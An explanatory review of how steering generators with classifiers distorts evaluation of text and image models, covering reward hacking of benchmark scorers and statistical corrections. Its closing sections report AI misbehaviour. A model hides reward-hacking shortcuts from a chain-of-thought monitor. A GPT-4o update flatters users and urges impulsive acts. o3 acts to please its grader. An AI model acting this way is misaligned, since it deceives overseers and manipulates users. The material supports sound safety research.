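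Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and won't help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline but can't be used to score new outputs. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers with fixed versions. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so replacing Perspective with it would keep much of the same definition of toxicity.

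Later comparisons with human labels mostly concern text that people wrote. In one comparison, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's best F1 score for detecting incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress was 0.33. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. The result is poor, though Jigsaw didn't design Perspective for this task, and we can learn little from it about how steering changes the errors.

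### Guiding images with a classifier

Image generation has its own version of PPLM. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears. In *classifier guidance*, a classifier looks at the half-finished image z at every step, and its gradient shifts the model's next step towards images that the classifier assigns to the chosen class c. The result is approximately a sample from

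p(z | c) × p(c | z)^w

up to a constant, where w sets the strength of the guidance. With w = 4, if the classifier gives one image twice the probability of belonging to the class that it gives another, guidance makes the first image 16 times as likely relative to the second.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, saw a problem with the usual metrics for these images, which also depend on an image classifier. The Inception score is higher when a classifier can confidently assign each image to a class, which is close to what classifier guidance optimises. FID compares the internal features that a pretrained network computes for generated and real images. Ho and Salimans wrote that classifier guidance could be seen as "attempting to confuse an image classifier with a gradient-based adversarial attack". Such an attack makes small, targeted changes to an image that alter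 the classifier's answer without making the image any more like the class. If these changes carry over from one classifier to another, the metrics could improve without the images getting better.

To test this, they removed the classifier. Their model learned to predict the noise ε in an image both with and without knowing the class, and they exaggerated the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w) × ε(z, c) − w × ε(z)

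Classifier-free guidance produced a trade-off similar to that of classifier guidance, in which stronger guidance raised the Inception score and eventually worsened FID. High scores therefore don't depend on following a classifier's gradient. Classifier guidance could still get part of its score from the classifier's mistakes, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways. Circular grading is still in use. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) measures control by running the guiding classifier on the finished images, and uses FID to check their quality.

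### CLIP's verdict and people's

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge images from GLIDE, an OpenAI model with 3.5 billion parameters that generates images from captions. They guided the model either without a classifier or with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They also used CLIP to grade the images.

They steered generation with a larger CLIP model that they had trained on noisy images, and graded the results with the public CLIP. Both models had the same training objective, and half of the steering model's training data came from the datasets used to train the public CLIP. The grading model was therefore separate from the steering model but could still share many of its errors.

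At the same FID, CLIP guidance achieved much higher CLIP scores than classifier-free guidance. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was finding adversarial examples for the grading model. They showed people pairs of images and asked which was more photorealistic or which matched the caption better, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. People reversed CLIP's ranking. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which convert to these expected shares of wins:

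| Comparison | Photorealism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free over CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |
| CLIP guidance over no guidance | 52% | 69% |

The second row shows that CLIP guidance did make images match their captions better, so its high CLIP score partly reflected a real improvement. But the score overstated that improvement enough to rank the wrong method first.

The comparison is imperfect because the CLIP scores come from small images over a range of guidance strengths, while people judged larger versions at the strength that earlier raters had liked best for each method. Images with stronger CLIP guidance might have shown a wider gap between CLIP's scores and human opinion.

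Using CLIP to choose among finished images seems safer than following its gradient. In a separate test, human raters said GLIDE's images matched the caption better than those of DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI model, in 83% of comparisons. That share fell to 71% when CLIP picked the best of DALL-E's candidates, so the selection had improved DALL-E's images according to the raters. This fits the theory, since choosing the best of n candidates can make a given text or image at most n times as likely as before.

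### A benchmark's scorer as the reward

More recent work trains image models directly on the scorer of a public benchmark. GenEval checks whether an image contains what its prompt asked for. It runs an object detector, reads off the number, colours and positions of the objects, and applies fixed rules. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used this scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model. For counting, the reward is

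1 − |objects drawn − objects requested| / objects requested

so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. The training prompts came from GenEval's own scripts, and the researchers removed any that matched a test prompt.

The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%. To look for side effects, Liu and colleagues used models that predict image quality or human preference to grade images generated from a different set of prompts.

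| Version | GenEval | DeQA (quality) | ImageReward (preference) | UnifiedReward (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |

GenEval gives the two trained versions the same score, although the one without the penalty produces much worse images. The paper concludes that a KL penalty does more than early stopping would. Gao and colleagues found no such advantage in their experiments with language models, but they compared runs at equal KL divergence rather than equal reward.

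Some of the gain is real. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for placing objects correctly beside or above one another rose from 0.29 to 0.54, and the counting score rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The model had trained on prompts for two to four objects, but its accuracy for five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%. However, GenEval's own scorer measured that accuracy, and the spatial and counting scores on T2I-CompBench++ also rely on an object detector.

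GenEval mistakenly rejects some images that people accept. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a paper on image models that learn from a critic's feedback, cites a comparison in which people judged 96.7% of the images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image correct, while GenEval passed only 82.1%.

 

*EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering image models during generation, found the same kind of error in GenEval and therefore relies mainly on GenEval2, a harder successor from 2025. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of EPIC's images that GenEval had rejected and accepted 190 of them. Nobody reviewed the images that GenEval had passed, so this audit mainly reveals false alarms, as does the sample of high-scoring texts in the toxicity study.

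The Gemini figures give a rough upper limit on the GenEval score a model can reach without adapting to its detector. GenEval passed at most 82.1/96.7, or 85%, of Gemini's correct images, assuming it passed no wrong ones. A generator that followed every prompt perfectly in Gemini's style would therefore score about 85%. Flow-GRPO's model scores 95%, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a later method at 97%. These models must also have learned to draw objects in a way that the detector recognises easily. Their scores may still be close to the true share of correct images, but the training distorts the comparison with other models, since a generator that people judge to be 96.7% correct ranks far below them.

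In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image model, Janus-Pro-1B, on one reward at a time. An object-detector reward led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and scores for quality and human preference fell. A reward that predicts human preference led to garish colours and images that followed their prompts less closely. Combining the two helped only partly. Every reward also left distortions such as duplicated limbs.

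The usual outside evaluators often miss such distortions. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people saw visible distortions in one image but not the other. Counting ties as half, DeQA preferred the clean image in 51% of pairs, a popular aesthetic score in 42%, UnifiedReward in 65% and ImageReward in 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. DeQA's steady score for the KL-penalised version of Flow-GRPO is therefore weak evidence that its images have no such flaws, even though DeQA did detect the collapse without the penalty.

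Another failure is a loss of variety, which evaluators miss when they judge one image at a time. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, a model of human preference, without a KL penalty, all the quality and preference scores not used in training rose, but different random seeds gave nearly identical images. A person rating single images would probably have missed this too.

A critic can also pass on patterns unrelated to the attribute. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied image models that learn from a critic's rewritten prompts, and told the critic to add sunset light to every scene. With two existing training methods, the share of sunset images rose from 2.2% to more than 80%, while the images matched their prompts little better or worse than before. The main judge belonged to the same model family as the critic, so they added a judge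 from another family and a detector-based test.

Human ratings of models trained this way are less common. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on PickScore tends to reduce image quality and that training for accurate lettering slightly harms aesthetics. Its method keeps updating the reward model during training. Raters preferred that method for image quality in 70% of comparisons when PickScore was the reward, and for aesthetics in 85.3% when accurate lettering was.

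### How far to trust the raters

How much human raters disagree depends on the question. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In the DeepMind study, it was 0.49 for the toxicity of the unsteered model's texts. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), it was 0.72 for how well images match their descriptions. Narrow questions improve agreement further. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), annotators judged whether an image met one specific requirement, and individual annotators matched the consensus of the others about 95% of the time.

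Toxicity is harder to break into such questions. The DeepMind raters were unsure whether to count sarcasm, neutral reports of war, quoted insults, or rudeness towards Nazis as toxic. More raters would give a more precise average opinion on these cases, but they wouldn't settle what "toxic" should mean.

The raters' instructions can also bring back some of the circularity. Welbl and colleagues adapted their instructions from Perspective's annotation guidelines, which made the human and automatic scores comparable but also gave the raters and the classifier the same definition of toxicity. If that definition leaves out a kind of harm, both will tend to miss it.

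Raters can be misled by appearances as well. Nichol and colleagues blurred GLIDE's images by passing them through part of DALL-E, then compared them again with DALL-E's CLIP-selected images. As expected, GLIDE won fewer comparisons for photorealism. But its share of wins for matching the caption also fell, from 71% to 63% in one setting and from 69% to 61% in another. Blurring may have erased some details the captions mentioned. It seems at least as likely that people gave attractive images credit for accuracy. If so, a generator that learned to make prettier pictures could raise its human score for following prompts.

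Papers don't always give readers enough information to judge such problems. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed human evaluations of image models and found shortcomings in reliability and transparency.

Human ratings are also expensive. For most versions of the DeepMind model, Perspective scored 2.5 million prompted continuations, while people rated 300. In the DeepMind survey, 62% of raters said the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language. Researchers can reduce the number of texts people have to read by combining a few human labels with a classifier's labels for the rest.

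## Re-scoring published systems and correcting classifier counts

A panel of classifiers is a cheaper check than human labels, and it may be less biased than any single classifier if its members make different mistakes. Lorandi and Belz used such panels to re-score 12 existing text generators.

Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, in September 2023. Of 380 papers, 201 dealt with controlled generation, 110 of those presented a new method, and 44 of the new methods controlled sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten of the 44 came with both code and trained models, so checking the other 34 would have meant rebuilding them. Lorandi and Belz dropped two systems whose topics didn't match the rest. They added two that most of the selected papers used for comparison, and two general-purpose chat models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B.

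### Eight scores before and after

For sentiment, the panel consisted of a DistilBERT and a T5 model, both trained on the film-review dataset SST-2, and a DeBERTa model trained on Yelp reviews. A system's control score was the average of the three models' scores. Six systems had published results on one of the same prompt sets, which allowed eight comparisons.

| System | Attribute | Original paper | Panel | Change |
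|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% | −8.1 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8% | 89.7% | −8.1 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% | −15.2 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% | −44.9 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% | −2.1 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% | +3.4 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% | +13.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1% | 76.5% | +27.4 |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31, which is not statistically significant with eight pairs.

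For at least four of the six systems (Prior CTG, BOLT, DExperts and PPLM), the original score already came from a classifier that had not steered the generator. The comparison is therefore mostly between one outside evaluator and three, so the drops in score don't measure how much circular scoring inflates a result.

The prompts changed along with the evaluator. BOLT's original score came from 15 prompts and the new one from 35. For PPLM, the re-run put the name of the target sentiment in front of each prompt, which could by itself push GPT-2 towards that sentiment and help explain the higher score.

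### Two re-runs at chance level

The largest fall, for DExperts, almost certainly comes from a faulty re-run. The setting α controls how strongly DExperts steers the text. Liu and colleagues originally set it to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text, but the appendix of the 2026 study lists α = 0, which switches the steering off.

The scores fit this explanation. As in the Mix and Match experiment, half the targets were positive and half negative, so unsteered text should score about 50%. The three classifiers gave DExperts 50.5%, 50.3% and 50.4%.

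Multi CTG, a system that controls several attributes at once, shows the same pattern. Its output matched the target sentiment 50.1% of the time, the target topic (one of four) 24.9% of the time, and both together 12.5% of the time. Those are the rates expected from guessing. Two years earlier, the same two researchers had run Multi CTG with its original code and measured 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topic.

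The table of eight comparisons includes DExperts but not Multi CTG. Without DExperts, the correlation between old and new scores rises from 0.31 to 0.74, and the new scores are on average 1.5 points higher than the published ones. Seven pairs are too few to establish much, but the study's conclusion that published claims may substantially misrepresent what these systems can do depends heavily on the DExperts row, which is probably wrong.

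### Prior CTG with its original classifier

The earlier measurements come from Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*. They ran the original code for Prior CTG and Multi CTG on the original 35 prompts and scored the resulting texts with the original classifiers. The version of Prior CTG in the table scored 99.3% for sentiment (published as 99.7%) and 98.2% for topic (published as 97.8%). All 31 pairwise rankings of the versions matched the published ones.

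The published Prior CTG scores are therefore reproducible, and the fall to 91.6% must come from something that changed between the two re-runs. A change in the generator's settings looks at least as likely a cause as the panel, because the original DeBERTa classifier is also a member of the panel. Over all four sets of prompts, it scored Prior CTG at 92.3%, within about half a point of the other two members.

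But the 35 original prompts are only 0.5% of the total, so DeBERTa could still have scored the system at 99% on them, in which case the other two classifiers would have averaged about 88%. DeBERTa's separate score for the 35 prompts would settle the question, but the study reports only the panel's average for them.

The rule for counting a success on topic also changed. The original evaluator has four yes-or-no classifiers, one per topic, and its script apparently used only the one for the intended topic. In 2026, Lorandi and Belz counted a success only if the intended topic scored highest of the four. A text about a software company might pass as both business and technology under the first rule but only as one of them under the second, so the score can be lower even with the same texts and classifiers.

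The 2024 report also found that the Prior CTG paper names Perspective as its toxicity evaluator, but the developers' script uses a DeBERTa model trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Prior CTG was trained on the same comments. Lorandi and Belz tried both evaluators, and the DeBERTa scores came closer to the published ones. If DeBERTa produced the published figures, the evaluator had more in common with the generator than readers could have known from the paper.

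### BOLT's scores from classifiers and people

BOLT also has human ratings, which help in judging its fall from 80.1% to 64.9%. The system adds adjustable biases to GPT-2's next-token scores. It writes a text, uses a classifier's gradient to improve the biases, and repeats this up to eight times, keeping the text with the best combined score for sentiment and fluency. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) compared BOLT with Mix and Match and with MuCola, another gradient-based method. They evaluated each system with the internal classifier that guides generation, an outside classifier, and human ratings of 90 texts, each rated by two annotators.

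| System | Internal classifier | Outside classifier | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuCola | 93.2% | 86.6% | 65.0% |
| BOLT | 95.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% |
| Mix and Match | 96.1% | 85.0% | 33.9% |

People ranked the three systems in the opposite order from the internal classifier. BOLT's internal and outside classifiers are both RoBERTa models trained on Yelp reviews, so they may share many errors.

Some of the gap between the outside classifier and people arises because only the people had a neutral option, as in the PPLM study. If every text people didn't accept was neutral, and the classifier labelled half of those with the intended sentiment by chance, it would have scored MuCola at 82.5%, BOLT at 78.4% and Mix and Match at 67.0%. The actual scores for MuCola and BOLT are close to these, but Mix and Match's is 18 points higher, so the classifier probably did overrate Mix and Match. One of Mix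 and Match's supposedly positive texts reads: "The lake was immense, so billy was brought up and we helped him."

For BOLT, the same calculation suggests that the original 80.1% was about right for a classifier with only two labels. The panel's classifiers also have two labels, so their much lower score may mean that the re-run produced worse texts, rather than that the original evaluator scored texts too high.

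### What a panel can't settle

The panel disagreed most about GeDi. DistilBERT gave it 95.0% for sentiment, T5 97.6% and DeBERTa 81.0%. A paper that used only one of these classifiers could have reported any of the three figures, depending on which it chose.

DeBERTa may be the inaccurate classifier. When Lorandi and Belz tested the classifiers on Yelp reviews, DeBERTa correctly labelled only 73% of the positive ones, even though it was the only one of them trained on Yelp. GeDi's scores were almost perfect when the target was negative but lower and more variable when it was positive, as would happen if one classifier labelled too few texts as positive.

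The ranking depends on whether the classifiers' scores are averaged or decided by majority vote. Prior CTG ranks first by average score (92.6%) and third by majority vote, while GeDi ranks third by average score (91.2%) and first by majority vote (97.4%). Lorandi and Belz chose the average because DeBERTa agrees least with the other two classifiers, so a vote would mostly reflect those two. But averaging gives a faulty classifier a third of the weight, while voting lets two classifiers that share an error outvote a correct one. We can't tell which of these problems affected GeDi without human labels.

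Some of the panel's classifiers also came from the evaluated systems' own papers. DeBERTa was Prior CTG's original evaluator, and DisCup's paper used a DistilBERT trained on SST-2. These two systems had the highest average scores. This could be a coincidence, since Prior CTG scores about the same on all three classifiers and DisCup does nearly as well on T5 as on DistilBERT. Still, the developers may have tuned their systems to score well on these classifiers, and a panel that excluded them would remove this concern.

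### How classifier errors distort a count

Whether one classifier or three do the scoring, the method is still to count positive verdicts, which statisticians call *classify-and-count*. The result depends on two error rates as well as on the truth:

measured rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

The classifier's *hit rate* is the share it accepts of the outputs that have the attribute, and its *false-positive rate* is the share it accepts of the outputs that don't.

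Suppose 60% of a generator's reviews are positive, and the classifier has a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The measured rate is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%, close to the true 60%.

Now suppose the developer steers the generator with this classifier. The steering does not make any more reviews positive, but it favours failures that the classifier accepts, so the false-positive rate rises to 60%. The measured rate becomes 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 81%.

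Averaging over a panel of classifiers would reduce this error. If two other classifiers kept the old error rates, the three would average (81 + 59 + 59)/3, or about 66%. That is much closer to the truth but still too high, and it would be higher if the other two shared some of the steering classifier's errors.

The developer could also solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

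Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the error rates from before the steering, it gives (0.81 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 84%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 81%. With the current error rates, it gives (0.81 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 60%, which is the true rate.

Estimating the classifier's error rates therefore requires labeled outputs from the steered generator. Its accuracy on film reviews written by people, or on text from the unsteered model, can't be used instead, and a developer who increases the steering strength needs to label new outputs.

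### Error rates borrowed from another model

Evaluations that use a language model as the judge have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a *calibration set* labelled by both people and the judge. Reusing those rates for other models avoids the expense of collecting a set for each one, but it is safe only if the judge's error rates are effectively the same for every model (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Steering a generator with the judge undermines that condition.

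Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. The correction divides by J, so any mistake in the error rates affects the corrected estimate more as J shrinks. In the example above, steering lowers J from 0.90 to 0.35. A one-point error in the measured rate then shifts the corrected estimate by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 before steering.

J can also differ a lot between models that nobody has steered towards the judge. When Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison of the two models, correcting both with the same error rates ranked the wrong model higher, with high apparent confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, borrowed error rates could also make a comparison less accurate than the raw counts.

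An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the classifier only for an adjustment:

estimate = human rate + λ × (classifier's rate on all outputs − classifier's rate on the labelled outputs)

Suppose people accept 58 of 100 steered reviews, and the classifier accepts 80 of the same 100 and 81% of the full set. The PPI++ estimate is then between 58% and 59% for any λ from 0 to 1. The classifier's false positives raise both of its rates, so they mostly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The weight λ depends on how informative the classifier is, so a useless classifier has little effect on the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable as J fell, but it needs labels for each generator.

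### A Bayesian correction

In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) apply a correction to controlled generation that also allows for uncertainty in the error rates. They collected 600 human-rated outputs and 60,000 automatically rated ones, half stories and half images. Three language models each generated 10,000 very short stories with a given title and a positive, neutral or negative tone. Three image models each generated 10,000 pictures of a given number of animals.

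Two researchers labelled 100 outputs from each generator and settled their disagreements by discussion. They had agreed on 257 of the 300 stories before the discussion. Three classifiers then rated the stories. The table gives the percentage with the intended tone.

| Generator | People (100 stories) | DistilBERT | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 79.7 |
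| Llama 2 7B | 80 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.6 |

All three classifiers understated the success rate. The generators followed prompts and no classifier steered them, so there was no reason to expect the usual inflation.

The method works as follows:

1. Use the human labels to work out which values of the true rate, hit rate and false-positive rate are plausible, and how plausible each one is.
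2. For each combination of the three values, use the classify-and-count formula to predict how many of the remaining 9,900 outputs the classifier should accept.
3. Give more weight to combinations whose prediction is close to the actual count.
4. Report the weighted average of the true rates, and their spread as the uncertainty.

For Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 accepted 75 of the 87 stories that people had accepted and none of the other 13. Putting these rates directly into the correction formula gives 79.7/0.862, or 92%, whereas the human labels alone give 87%. Each figure has its own sampling error. The Bayesian estimate is about 89%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 3.4 for the human labels alone.

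The correction also made comparisons between generators less certain. The human labels gave an 85% probability that Llama 3.3 70B is better than Llama 2 7B. DistilBERT's raw counts gave a probability of 0%, because with 10,000 verdicts even a biased difference looks certain. After correction, the probability was 74%.

For images, the corrected results were less clear. People accepted 61 of 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 65 of 100 from FLUX.1, which gives Stable Diffusion a 28% chance of being the better of the two. The corrected estimates of that chance from three automatic counters were 47%, 62% and 83%. These are more sensible than the certainty Saaro and colleagues report for the raw counts, but two of the three still favour Stable Diffusion, even though people accepted more of FLUX.1's pictures.

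Their main test of the method is itself partly circular. It checks whether the corrected estimates agree with the human labels, but the correction uses those same labels, so some agreement is guaranteed. Comparing the estimates with a second set of human labels, not used in the correction, would have been a stronger test.

Saaro and colleagues conclude that every generator needs its own calibration labels. Their story results are weak evidence for this, since GPT-5's hit rate was between 86% and 88% for all three language models. Their image results are more convincing because the object detector YOLOv8 accepted 10 of the 39 pictures in which Stable Diffusion had drawn the wrong number of animals, but only 1 of 95 such pictures from Stable Cascade.

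### How many labels it takes

With 100 human labels, adding GPT-5's classifications of the remaining 9,900 stories improved the estimate only as much as about 87 to 104 extra human labels would have, depending on the generator. Adding DistilBERT's classifications was equivalent to 28 to 59 extra human labels. The best result for images was equivalent to about 270, and in one case the automatic classifications made the estimate less certain than the human labels alone.

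More classifier verdicts would barely help, because they only make the measured rate more precise. Only human labels can reduce the uncertainty about the classifier's hit rate and false-positive rate. In simulations, Saaro and colleagues found that with 500 human labels, 10,000 verdicts from a classifier as good as GPT-5 would be worth about 480 more human labels.

One hundred labels are enough to expose a large bias, but not to rank similar generators. If two generators had true success rates of 61% and 65%, a developer using only human labels would need about 2,300 labels per generator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

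Steering makes the classifier's verdicts even less useful. When combined with an unlimited number of verdicts, B human labels give about as precise an estimate as B/(1 − ρ²) labels would alone, where ρ is the correlation between the classifier's verdicts and the human labels. In the earlier example, where 60% of the reviews are positive, 100 human labels would be equivalent to about 510 before steering, but only about 124 once the false-positive rate has risen to 60%. A developer with only 100 labels would therefore do better to combine them with verdicts from a classifier that wasn't used for steering.

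## Reports from the training of deployed language models

Companies that train large language models sometimes publish accounts of what went wrong. These accounts cover training methods used in real products, but they seldom include the controls of a planned experiment.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might edit the tests so that the broken program passes.

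Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures for the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

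Google examined both the model's reasoning and its solutions. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

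If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A count based on the reasoning would have shown a 10% fall. Correcting it with the original hit rate of 88.8% would still have given about 90 shortcuts at the end instead of 126. The vocabulary fell by much more than 10%, so the reasoning probably became less explicit even where it still mentioned a shortcut.

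The reasoning had been useful evidence because its wording didn't directly affect the reward, but the penalty made it do so. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward of 1, and mentioning it reduces the reward by 0.5. Avoiding the shortcut earns 0, taking it openly earns 0.5, and taking it silently earns 1. If the penalty rises to 2, taking it openly earns −1, but taking it silently still earns 1. A larger penalty therefore increases the advantage of silence without reducing the reward for the shortcut itself. This is causal Goodhart, because the penalty acts on a sign of the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

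A second classifier reading the same reasoning would have had the same problem, because even a perfect classifier can't find a shortcut that the text doesn't mention. Google could detect these shortcuts with a separate measure based on the solutions, although that measure is also only a proxy for cheating.

Google also reported a comparison run, which is unusual for a company report. In this similar run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which reinforcement learning might have produced without it.

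### When a company finds no harm

OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. It found no clear reduction in how useful the reasoning was for monitoring, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make monitoring less reliable.

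The two companies' findings may be compatible. A penalty aimed directly at shortcuts may change how a model writes about them much more than a grader that sees the reasoning while scoring something else does. The training pressure could also differ in strength and duration.

A finding of no harm depends on which tests the company ran. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, assessed OpenAI's evidence. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. That percentage is one person's judgement, but the review gives readers an assessment from outside the company.

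The two cases published by Google and OpenAI are not a random sample of training runs, so they can't show how often such errors happen or do damage. Google used its case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning, and a harmless accident would have illustrated this poorly. OpenAI had more reason to look for reassuring evidence, because people were already using the affected models. These incentives don't make either account false.

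### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

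OpenAI trains its deployed language models on a combination of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

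Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions by how users respond to them. They seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

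OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test resembles a circular evaluation because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and similar ratings had helped train the model. But the test also used side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and its ratings came from people responding to new answers. Errors peculiar to the training ratings would therefore not automatically recur in the test.

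A general preference for agreeable answers would be a shared error, though, because it would affect both sets of ratings. A test with more people would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown how much of that approval was for flattery.

The fixed tests failed because they didn't measure sycophancy, so they could miss it without sharing an error with the reward signal. The episode therefore involved both circular evaluation and a gap in what OpenAI tested.

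After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days before concluding that the model wasn't behaving as expected. User feedback may therefore have helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. Users can miss problems when they rate a single flattering answer, then notice them over several conversations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that OpenAI hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

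The expert testers look like the best evaluators in hindsight, but this is a single case, and it is known because the update failed. If testers are often uneasy about updates that turn out well, their unease is weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens.

It also doesn't report a comparison run without the new user ratings, or sycophancy scores for the two versions. Its explanation is plausible, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell how much of the sycophancy came from optimising for the ratings rather than from the other changes. The case does show that a bad update can do well in user tests.

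OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. But if developers keep revising a model until it passes such a test, the test is no longer a fully independent evaluation.

### Does training make models side with their grader?

A model may also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, even when its users or developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this *reward-seeking* and present a way to measure it.

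A reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from one that follows its developers' intentions, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A model's written reasoning only partly helps to tell them apart. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Telling a model what the grader wants is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the instruction as a test.

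Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might want double quotation marks while users want single ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
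3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If R is the share of solutions with double quotation marks, the gap is

R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model can't copy its behaviour from them.

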